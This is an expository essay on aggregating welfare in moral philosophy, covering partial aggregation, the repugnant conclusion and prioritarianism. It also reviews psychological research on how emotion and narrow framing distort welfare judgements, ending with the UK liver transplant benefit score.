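Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) defends the opposite conclusion, that preventing enough mild headaches can be worth more than saving a life. The argument starts with a harm slightly less bad than death, such as total paralysis. Plausibly, ten people's total paralysis is worse than one death, and ten cases of each lesser harm are worse than one case of the harm just above it. If ten such steps lead from death down to a mild headache, then 10 billion mild headaches are worse than one death. A critic must either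 find a step where no number of cases of the lesser harm could be worse than one case of the greater, or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Both replies are hard to accept because each step seems plausible.

Norcross added that most people already accept such exchanges. A lower speed limit on motorways would save a small number of lives, but few people think a government must impose one, even though everyone else gains only a shorter journey from the higher limit. This example is weaker than the chain of harms because each driver gains from the higher limit and runs a small share of the risk. Each might therefore reasonably accept it for her own sake, whereas Jones has nothing to gain from staying where he is.

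Parfit raised a problem for the view that it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of people an extra minute. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member. If it always chooses the year, each person gains one year, but if it always chooses the minute for everyone else, each person gains about a million minutes, or about two years.

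For a utilitarian, a choice that is wrong when made a million times is also wrong when made once, because the value of a minute does not depend on what the community chooses at other times. But the repeated choices give each person two years, and nobody objects to adding up gains within one life. A single choice gives no one more than a minute, so someone who objects to adding gains across persons can consistently judge that choice differently.

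### Partial aggregation

Many philosophers want to free Jones and also save the five. They hold that smaller claims may be added up against a larger one, but only if they are serious enough compared with it. In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve proposed an influential version of this view, which Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, set out in full. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
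2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
4. The right choice is the one that meets the greatest sum of relevant claims, each counted according to its strength.

Voorhoeve decides whether a smaller claim is relevant to a larger one by asking whether a person may put her own smaller claim ahead of a stranger's larger one. The loss of two legs is relevant to a death because a person may keep her legs even if giving them up would save a stranger's life. Migraines are irrelevant because she may not let the stranger die to avoid one. Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 participants in all and found that the judgements behind partial aggregation are widespread. However, participants' views on how far people may favour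 themselves did not significantly correlate with which claims they treated as relevant. In *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, Brown (2022) makes the more basic objection that Voorhoeve's test ties two unrelated questions together, since the more selfishness someone permits, the more adding they have to accept.

The rules cause problems when a rescuer can help only one of three groups. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor.

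| What each person faces | People | Strength of each claim | Sum of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss of a leg | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Chronic headaches | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |

Between the life and the legs, the legs are relevant and outweigh the life by 20,000 to 10,000. Between the legs and the headaches, the headaches are relevant and outweigh the legs by 40,000 to 20,000. But between the life and the headaches, each claim to relief from a headache is only a ten-thousandth as strong as the claim to life, so none of the headaches counts and the rescuer should save the life. The headaches therefore take priority over the legs, the legs over the life, and the life over the headaches.

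When the rescuer can reach all three groups, the dying person's claim makes the headaches irrelevant, and she should save the legs. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) describe a similar case, adapted from Norcross, in which a boulder cuts the rescuer off from the dying person while she is on her way to save the legs. The headaches now compete only with the legs, so she should turn round and treat the headaches. Losing the option of saving the dying person has changed what she ought to do, even though she was never going to take that option.

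Some defenders accept these results. They point out that their view is about what people ought to do, not which outcomes are better, so it doesn't commit them to a circle of outcomes each better than the last. On this view a headache still matters, but the rescuer should set it aside when someone nearby is dying and count it again once that person is beyond help. This makes the rescuer's change of course understandable, though it would be hard to explain to the 200 people about to lose a leg.

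Liao and Lim prefer a fixed threshold. Harms above it take away something people need for the basic activities of a human life, and include death, paralysis, the loss of a finger and a very bad case of flu. Liver spots, grazes and hangovers fall below it. Harms above the threshold can be added together and weighed against one another, but harms below it never count against those above. If chronic headaches fall below the threshold, saving the legs takes priority over both saving the life and preventing the headaches. If they fall above it, preventing enough headaches takes priority over saving both the life and the legs. Either way, the ranking is no longer circular.

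The drawback is a sharp break at the threshold, where one harm just above it outweighs any number just below. Norcross designed his chain of small steps to make such a break hard to believe. Liao and Lim also hold that when all the claims fall below the threshold, people may meet either set, which would permit someone to treat one hangover when she could have treated a thousand.

Groups with mixed claims raise a further problem, which the philosopher Joe Horton called a fatal dilemma for partial aggregation. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates it with a hospital that can help only one of two wards. One ward has a dying patient and the other has five patients who will each lose a limb. On Hart's figures, the hospital should help the five. In a separate choice, it should help 1,000 people who will each lose a finger rather than 100 who face paraplegia.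 Administrators then put the dying patient with the 100 and the five with the 1,000. Hart holds that the hospital should now help the dying patient and the 100, even though it should help neither in the separate choices.

Hart shows that no version of partial aggregation can escape this kind of reversal. If the hospital had first compared the dying patient with the lost fingers, and the paraplegia with the lost limbs, the dying patient and the 100 would have won both times. He argues that the reversal is tolerable because value often depends on combinations, as when a football team beats another whose players are all individually better. But footballers help each other play, whereas patients don't make each other's injuries worse by sharing a ward. Merging the wards changes only which claims compete, so Hart's argument will satisfy only someone who already believes that a claim's weight depends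 on the claims it competes with.

Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, argues that the conflict goes deeper than any one set of rules. Take two modest principles, with made-up figures:

- An outcome gets no worse if one very badly off person gains 10 units, even though any number of well-off people lose 1 unit each.
- An outcome gets no worse if 100 people gain 5 units each, even though one person loses 1 unit.

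A population of 6 badly off people and 6,600 well-off ones shows how the two principles conflict. The principle that protects the badly off is applied first, once for each of the six. Each badly off person gains 10 units, and each well-off person loses 6. The second principle then allows a transfer that takes 1 unit from a badly off person and gives 5 units each to 100 well-off people. This is repeated eleven times for each of the six, with a different hundred every time, so each badly off person loses 11 units and each well-off person gains 5. Everyone ends up 1 unit worse off than at the start, although no step made things worse according to the principles. No transitive ranking can accept both principles and also hold that an outcome is worse if it is worse for everybody.

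Sakamoto proposes accepting a small loss to one person only when a large enough proportion of the population benefits, rather than a fixed number of people. This removes the contradiction, but the rule may give a different answer for two identical towns considered together than for one considered alone.

In a draft, Wu tries to undermine the compromise with a case that involves no choice between harms. Suppose a careless stage manager makes a show start a few minutes late for a googol viewers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the delay matters enormously, people's intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and so are poor evidence that small harms become irrelevant beside large ones. If it hardly matters, small harms seem not to add up even when nothing more serious competes with them. A defender could answer that a harm's importance depends on the alternatives.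 Wu finds this baffling, since a leaking sink matters more than a wobbly table whatever it would cost to fix either.

The dispute was still open in September 2025. In *Partial Aggregation*, their programme for a workshop in Manchester, Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé (2025) listed the consistency of partial aggregation among the unanswered questions. Voorhoeve and Sakamoto presented a new egalitarian version of the view at the workshop.

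### Utility monsters and enormous populations

Two other famous objections concern where the welfare in a total comes from. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose 100 people have 10 units of welfare each, and the monster, which starts with none, gains 20 units for every 10 that someone gives up. If they all give up everything, the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and the monster has all of it.

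Refusing to add welfare across persons does not solve the problem of the utility monster. The monster would gain more than any one other person would lose, so a rule that favours the largest individual gain also favours the monster. The problem arises for anyone who looks only at the size of gains and ignores how badly off people are.

Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine such a creature. The monster in this example has a life 200 times as good as an ordinary person's, and people who try to picture it may picture only someone greedy. But he thought the same problem returned in a form that is easier to imagine, with a vast number of lives instead of one extremely good life. He called it the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A world of ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each has a total of 1 trillion. A world of two trillion people with 1 unit each, whose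 lives are barely worth living, has a total of 2 trillion, so anyone who maximises the total has to prefer it.

An argument that doesn't start from totals leads to the same conclusion. It begins with 10 billion people at welfare level 100. Adding 10 billion others at 50, whose lives are good and who affect nobody, hardly seems to make things worse. Moving everyone to 80 then raises the total from 1,500 billion to 1,600 billion and removes the inequality. So 20 billion people at 80 are better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating these steps eventually leads to the conclusion that an enormous population at 1 is better than the original 10 billion at 100. As with the chain of harms that ends in headaches, a critic must reject one of the steps or deny that betterness carries over from each step to the next.

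Harsanyi's theorem covers only a fixed population, so a utilitarian could accept it and still reject the repugnant conclusion. Maximising the average avoids the conclusion but has results that may be worse. If a million people live in torment at −10, adding another million at −9 counts as an improvement because it raises the average to −9.5. Another method subtracts a fixed amount, say 5 units, for each person. The 2 trillion lives at 1 then have a negative total. But adding one life of torment at −10 lowers the total by 15, while adding four lives at 1 lowers it by 16, so under this method it is better to create the one life of torment than the four lives at 1.

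### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians still add, but they give extra weight to the worse off by transforming each person's welfare first:

value = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

Here w₁ is the first person's welfare, and f rises with welfare, but more slowly as welfare increases. One example is the square root, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk used. It gives a small benefit to someone at 1 unit of welfare ten times the weight of the same benefit to someone at 100.

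Whether giving extra weight to the worse off favours the ten blind people over the 200 hay fever sufferers depends on where they all start. If the blind start at 0 and the hay fever sufferers at 100, helping the blind scores about 63 and helping the hay fever sufferers about 30. But if all 210 start at 0, helping the hay fever sufferers scores higher, by about 346 to 63, which is a bigger margin than on the utilitarian sum. Extra weight for the worse off therefore protects people with a large amount at stake only if they are also badly off.

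Parfit thought this was often the right result, and that people want to free Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. He thought small gains to many people should be added together if those people were the worst off. Someone who rejected all adding would have to prefer giving one adult fifty more years of life over giving a million children with cancer five more years each.

Scanlon, though, holds that no audience is large enough to justify leaving Jones where he is, whereas with finite weights some audience always is. Even when the 200 start at 100, A overtakes B once it helps 425 people, compared with 134 on the utilitarian sum.

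Prioritarianism handles the utility monster better than utilitarianism does. On the square-root formula, 100 people at 10 units score about 316, and a monster with 2,000 units scores about 45. The monster would need more than 100,000 units for feeding it to be an improvement. But the formula makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach. The 10 billion people at 100 score 100 billion, so slightly more than 100 billion people at 1 would outscore them, whereas a utilitarian would need more than a trillion.

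The formula also does not help someone who thinks Jim should not shoot, because it ranks outcomes regardless of who brings them about. It partly answers Rawls's separateness objection. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, argues that even if this objection defeats some forms of utilitarianism, it does not defeat a theory that judges acts by their outcomes and treats fair distribution as good in itself. A prioritarian can argue something similar, since she does not treat society as one large person who is indifferent to where the gains fall. But she still allows enough small gains to outweigh one person's ruin, so critics who objected to utilitarianism for that reason will object to prioritarianism too.

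A prioritarian could give the worst off absolute priority, so that no number of benefits to others outweighs any benefit to them. This is hard to accept, because it would mean giving a sweet to the most miserable person alive rather than preventing a plague among everyone else. In *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, Nojoumian observes that some prioritarian views take adding to an extreme and others take refusing to add to an extreme, and looks for a version between them. Sakamoto proves that a strong ban on imposing large losses for the sake of small gains leads to absolute priority for the worst off, given three further conditions: that it does not matter who is who, that a gain to someone with no loss to anyone is an improvement, and that duplicating the whole population changes no ranking. People who would protect Jones from a large loss, however many football fans would gain a little,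 may therefore be committed to absolute priority as well.

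## How feeling distorts judgements of welfare

Unlike prioritarians, who choose their weights deliberately, people also weight one another without meaning to. They may care more about one victim than another because they have seen a photograph of that victim, or because that victim belongs to a smaller group, even when both would gain the same amount. A utilitarian counts helping 1,000 people as a hundred times as good as helping ten, if each gains equally. In experiments, people's concern has usually grown far more slowly than the number of people in need, and has sometimes shrunk as that number rose.

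Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, call human emotions largely "innumerate". Saving 1,000 lives does not feel a hundred times better than saving ten. The usual explanation is that people have a quick, emotional way of thinking, which responds to specific and vivid things, and a slower one that handles numbers. Someone can picture one hungry child but not three million, so the larger number adds little to the feeling. Calculation by itself produces hardly any sympathy.

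The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed instead that people suppress their feelings when they expect compassion to require a lot of them. In one of their experiments, participants felt less for eight child refugees from Darfur than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. On this account, people understand the larger number well enough and are avoiding what compassion would require of them.

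Whatever the cause, a simple formula describes the pattern:

value = N^k

Here N is the number of people who benefit and k measures how strongly concern increases with N. When k = 1, everyone counts fully. When k = 0.5, helping a hundred times as many people is worth only ten times as much. The formula resembles the prioritarians' square root, but it applies to the number of people rather than to each person's welfare, so each person's weight depends on how many others need the same help.

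### Paying to save birds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see. The likely method was contingent valuation, in which people say what they would pay in a hypothetical market (Congressional Research Service, *Natural Resources*). Exxon funded a team of economists to test it. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in the Atlanta area. They described migrating waterfowl that die when they land in waste-oil ponds, and asked how much each respondent's household would pay in higher prices to have the ponds covered with nets. Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds the nets would save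 each year.

| Birds saved | Usable answers | Median payment | Average payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $25 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $25 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

If the payments measure value, each bird in the largest group had about a ninetieth of the weight of a bird in the smallest, and k was about 0.02. Valuing 200,000 birds as a hundred separate groups of 2,000 would give $8,000, but the respondents who considered them all at once offered $88. Most of the statistical tests showed no difference between the three groups. In one set of estimates the payment for 200,000 birds was higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. In a companion survey of 817 people about oil spills, those offered a programme for small spills were willing to pay slightly more than those offered one for all spills,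 including small ones.

The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so respondents who looked at the shares may have thought all three problems minor. Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that people who see a single number have a harder task than shoppers, who can compare products. He cited later surveys in which respondents saw several levels of damage and their answers tracked the amounts better, though such surveys may overstate what people would really pay. He still thought it difficult to establish whether valuations respond to quantity. The bird survey therefore shows how little an unfamiliar number can affect valuations when people see it alone, but the figure of 0.02 does not describe human concern in general.

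### One named child

In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Economists call the tendency to give more to a particular person than to statistical victims the identifiable victim effect. Jessica's story differed from a road-safety statistic in many ways, so *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tried to vary only whether the victim had been identified. Its field experiment asked people to donate towards a house for a poor family. Some read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one later. The first group gave more, although neither group learned anything about the family.

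In one of the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey and then invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Half read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. The others saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, with a few lines about her poverty. The first group gave an average of $1.17 and the second $2.83.

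Within each half, some participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In this group, donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims were $1.26, hardly more than before. In another experiment, 159 people gave $2.38 when they saw Rokia alone but only $1.43 when the statistics appeared beside her. In a further experiment, 165 people first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings. Those primed to feel gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and those primed to calculate gave her less than $1.60. Neither task changed donations to the statistical victims, so calculation, like the lesson, narrowed the gap by making people less generous to Rokia.

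In the first experiment, participants who read about Rokia did not report significantly more sympathy than those who read the statistics. But donations followed feelings most closely among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups. Reading about Rokia may have made people act on their sympathy without making them feel much more of it.

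Suppose a fund used the ratio of the two donations, about 2.4, as a welfare weight for Rokia, and had to choose between giving her 40 units of welfare and giving two unnamed children 40 units each. The true totals are 40 and 80, but the weight raises Rokia's total to about 97, so the fund would choose her even if it had estimated every child's gain correctly.

Later evidence suggests that the usual weight is much closer to one. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 tests and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identification therefore explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping, compared with about 6 per cent in Small and colleagues' first experiment. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues failed to replicate Small and colleagues' results.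 Maier and colleagues preregistered their methods and estimated an effect of zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3 per cent of the variation.

Small and colleagues' participants gave up real money, while Maier and colleagues used hypothetical donations. The failed replication therefore does not rule out an effect on real giving, though it makes a large, general effect hard to believe. The result would not reassure a utilitarian either. People who offer the same amount for one girl as for millions of hungry people are not favouring the girl, but they are still ignoring the millions. Maier and colleagues suggested that insensitivity to numbers describes this behaviour better than a bias towards individual victims.

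### Larger groups and larger shares

In some experiments, adding victims lowered concern. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found in 2005 that a single sick child, identified by name and face, caused more distress and drew larger contributions than a group of identified children. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave Swedish students the chance to donate to Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both together. Feelings and donations were lowest for the pair. Slovic and others call this compassion fade. It is a stranger distortion than giving each additional victim less weight, because valuing the pair below either child alone gives the second child a negative weight.

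Researchers have reported compassion fade in several countries, but part of the original pattern has not been replicated. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, another preregistered study, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment online with 2,003 Americans. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* reports that they found no difference in people's willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. Anyone who relies on compassion fade therefore has to show that the number of victims matters by itself, and Cameron and Payne's results suggest that it does only in some circumstances.

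People also respond to the share of a group they can save. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported in 1997 that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, revisits this finding. In another of the 1997 studies, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. These answers imply spending about $1,100 per life saved in the smaller group and $100 in the larger.

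Slovic and colleagues asked separate groups to rate an airport safety measure. One that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives got more support than one that would save 150. People can tell at once that 98 per cent is high because percentages run from 0 to 100, but a number of lives has no obvious top or bottom. The better-liked measure saves three fewer people, with no other gain in welfare to make up for it. Someone might defend a preference for large shares in other cases, for example by arguing that rescuing nearly half of a refugee camp keeps families and a community together, which is itself a gain in welfare.

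Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered the share of the group saved as one of four possible causes of the effect. Jessica was the only child in the well, so rescuing her saved 100 per cent of the group. Several teams, including theirs, found in the 1990s that proportions influence people more than absolute numbers do. The share saved cannot fully explain the identifiable victim effect, however, because Small and Loewenstein asked donors to house one family in both conditions.

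### Moving one child up the list

More empathy can distort a welfare sum rather than correct it, as C. Daniel Batson and colleagues showed in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list for help that would make her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to stay objective. All could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

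Suppose the help is worth 20 units to Sheri and 30 to the child next in line. Anyone who weights Sheri's benefit by more than 1.5 will rank her first, and helping her instead of the other child loses 10 units. The people who moved her were trying to help a sick child, but they made the outcome worse because they felt for only one of the children. In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to tasks. Those who favoured the person they felt empathy for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral.

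*Paradoxes of person-centred care* (Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues, 2020) applies this to nursing. Carers tend to feel more empathy for patients who resemble them or whom they like, so a ward that relies on empathy may neglect the others. Empathy doesn't always change behaviour, though. In a later experiment, 474 people chose between splitting €10 evenly with a stranger and keeping €8 of it. Taking the stranger's perspective increased their empathy but had no effect on the split. Those participants had to give up money to be generous, whereas moving Sheri required no sacrifice from the participants and disadvantaged other children instead.

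Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy favours people who are close by and cannot take in large numbers. But imagining what someone feels is partly voluntary, so a person can deliberately imagine the child next in line too. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, also reject the idea that people must choose between reasoning and empathy. Deliberately imagining the other child could correct a comparison between Sheri and that child, but it would help less in comparing one child with three million, since nobody can imagine three million children in turn.

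### What a donation measures

A donor could object that none of this shows she is bad at valuing welfare, because she wasn't trying to value it when she gave. Caviola and Greene report that people see charity as optional, and so think they may give to whatever moves them even when they know another charity would do more good. A woman who gives to Rokia need not believe that Rokia's hunger matters more than anyone else's, just as a man who buys his sister a present need not think she deserves it more than anyone else. In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch made a similar argument about surveys, that people who offer money for a public good are buying moral satisfaction, and saving 2,000 birds may provide as much of that as saving 200,000.

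The bird survey has some evidence for this. Of the 1,205 respondents, 206 gave no figure and another 95 answered zero as a protest, some because they thought the oil companies were responsible and should pay. Desvousges and colleagues excluded both groups, but some of those who named a sum may also have been answering a different question from the one the economists asked.

The donors in Pennsylvania also have a simpler defence. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or eleven million people are, so even a perfect utilitarian has no reason to give more just because the need is larger. Small and colleagues agree that no particular donation is correct, and claim only that people are inconsistent. The defence does not apply to the birds, because the payment there was to save all of them. Nor does it apply to the medical grant or Sheri's waiting list, where people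 were allocating someone else's resources. In Batson's other experiment, the participants who favoured the person they felt for did not think that doing so was fair.

Small and colleagues offer a defence of the bias. Giving would probably do more good if donors treated all victims alike, but in their study, teaching donors to be consistent cut average donations from $2.00 to $1.31. Favouring an identified child may therefore be a second-best arrangement that misdirects aid but raises more of it, although the gain is small if the effect is as weak as the meta-analysis suggests. A charity can avoid misdirecting aid by using one child's photograph to raise money and then spending the money where the need is greatest. It could not honestly do that with the appeal for Rokia, which told donors that their money would go to her.

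## How narrow framing distorts judgements of welfare

Narrow framing means judging one choice, group or period by itself when the outcome depends on a larger whole. Even a donor who cares equally about every child can get a sum of welfare wrong this way. People frame narrowly when they react only to the part of an outcome included in its description, when they consider choices one at a time although the effects combine, and when they stop counting benefits too early. In Britain, a limit on the years of benefit counted has affected who gets a liver transplant.

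### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine an outbreak of an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 people read that 400 would die under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option.

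The two versions describe the same programmes, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who counts lives could reasonably pick either. But the value of a life doesn't explain why most people prefer certainty in one version and the gamble in the other.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that this happens because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life affects them less the further they get from it. On the square-root curve, if the starting point is that everyone dies, saving 200 people scores √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble scores a third of √600, or about 8.2. If the starting point is that nobody dies, 400 certain deaths score −20 and the gamble scores about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. In a utilitarian sum for a fixed population, moving the starting point changes every option's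 total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The people in the experiment took their starting point from the wording, which changed their choice.

The same effect appears in choices between medical treatments. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reviews an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues on lung cancer. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath and 34 were alive five years later. All 100 who had radiation therapy survived the treatment, but only 22 were alive after five years. When respondents saw these figures as the number of patients still alive, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent when they saw the number who had died. The framing affected experienced doctors no less than patients.

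The effect has held up better than some findings about identified victims. In 1998 Anton Kühberger combined 136 papers, covering nearly 30,000 participants, and found a small to moderate average difference between frames of 0.31 standard deviations. Twenty years later he and Alexander Steiger reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for journals' preference for positive results, and the estimate rose to 0.52. In 2014 a large replication project led by Richard Klein found an effect of 0.60 for the disease problem itself, about half the original.

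Researchers disagree about whether the framing effect shows that people are inconsistent. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many participants read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. When he inserted the word "exactly", the effect vanished. If Mandel is right, many participants chose sensibly given how they understood the options. Their answers could still mislead a health minister who wanted to know which programme the public preferred, because participants would have been comparing different programmes from the ones she had in mind.

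### Choices considered one at a time

Tversky and Kahneman also gave 150 people two decisions and told them to look at both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain (84 per cent) and gambled on the loss (87 per cent), and 73 per cent did both. Only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair. Combining the two decisions shows what is wrong with the popular choice:

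| Pair of choices | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The second pair is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to 86 other people, every one of them chose it. Suppose the dollars were units of welfare, and two departments of a hospital each made the popular choice. The hospital's patients would be 10 units worse off than necessary, and neither department would see anything wrong with its own decision.

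Psychologists call the grouping of decisions choice bracketing. It also causes the problem in Parfit's community of a million people, who each lose about a year of life if they treat every choice as the only one.

People apply their ideas of fairness narrowly as well. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, ran experiments in which people divided tokens worth one cent and tokens worth two cents. Some tried to divide one kind of token fairly and ignored everyone's total earnings, so their decisions changed with the kind of token the experimenters drew attention to. Suppose Ann already has ten two-cent tokens and Bob has none, and someone has twenty one-cent tokens to share between them. Splitting these equally would leave Ann with 30 cents and Bob with 10, while giving Bob all twenty would leave them with 20 cents each. Exley and Kessler found similar behaviour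 in more realistic settings, including taxes. A government that shares out each of its programmes equally could leave large inequalities in what people receive altogether.

### Options seen alone and side by side

Each respondent in the bird survey saw only one number of birds, and each person who rated the airport safety measures saw only one measure. If the raters had seen both measures, they would probably have noticed that 98 per cent of 150 lives is fewer than 150.

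Christopher Hsee demonstrated this kind of reversal in 1998 with two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of which were broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger. Hsee argued that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. He thought people who saw only the larger set marked it down for its broken pieces because few of them knew whether 31 usable pieces was a lot.

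Donations to charity can reverse in the same way. In a second paper from 2005, Kogut and Ritov found that their single identified child lost its advantage over the group when people had to choose between the two. Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who considered one charity alone gave more if it spent little on administration, however many lives it saved per dollar, while people who compared two charities gave according to the lives saved. The percentage a charity spends on administration is easy to judge without a comparison, but few people know what it normally costs to save a life.

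These results suggest that anyone comparing welfare should set the options side by side. This usually helps, but it can also exaggerate differences. Hsee and Jiao Zhang showed in 2004 that people comparing two options overestimate how much small differences between them affect the happiness of someone who experiences only one. A comparison can also mislead if it leaves out a relevant feature. If the table for schemes A and B had shown how many people gain from each but not how much they gain, the wrong scheme would have looked ten times as good.

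### The liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) in March 2018. Livers had previously gone to transplant centres by region, and the centres gave them to patients according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the new scheme's aims as more years of life from each donated liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. It covers livers from donors whose brains have died, and for most adults who are not emergency cases it ranks patients across the whole country by a Transplant Benefit Score:

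score = expected days alive with the liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score resembles a utilitarian calculation with years of life in place of welfare, but both its terms count only the next five years.

For patients whom doctors assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, the score's formulas (run partly on synthetic data) give these median predictions in days:

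| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| With a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease, yet the older patients' median score was almost twice as high as the younger patients' (1,317 compared with 706).

The row for survival with a transplant explains most of this. Both groups are expected to live through about 87 per cent of the five years, so transplants seem to work equally well for everyone. At most 1,826 days of survival are counted for each patient, whether a 30-year-old who lives another four decades or a 65-year-old who lives another one. Differences in scores must therefore come mainly from how long patients would live without a transplant, and a younger patient's greater resilience lowers her score. If she would survive 861 days without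 a transplant, she could gain at most 965 days from one, even if it guaranteed her all five years. Three quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116.

Counting later years could reverse the order. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years. If this holds for both age groups, and survivors then live another 25 years if they are young and 10 if they are old, the later years would add about 21 years to the younger patient's expected survival with a transplant and 8.5 to the older patient's. After deducting a further year for the chance that the younger patient would have lived well beyond five years without a transplant, the younger patient's total gain would be about 22 years and the older patient's about 12.

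Those later years are invented, but evidence supports the general point. According to *Liver Disease in Older Adults*, a medical review, survival five years after a transplant differs only modestly with age, but after ten years 43.6 per cent of elderly recipients are alive, compared with 67.6 per cent of younger ones. NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Patients better off accepting a ‘poorer quality’ liver than waiting* (2024) puts the average gain from a transplant at 17 to 22 years. But the young do not always gain most. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* found average gains of 4.9 years for recipients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. The youngest gained less than the middle-aged partly because they lived longer without a transplant. The study's method also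 counts survival only up to a fixed date, albeit later than the UK's, so it too leaves out some of what young people gain.

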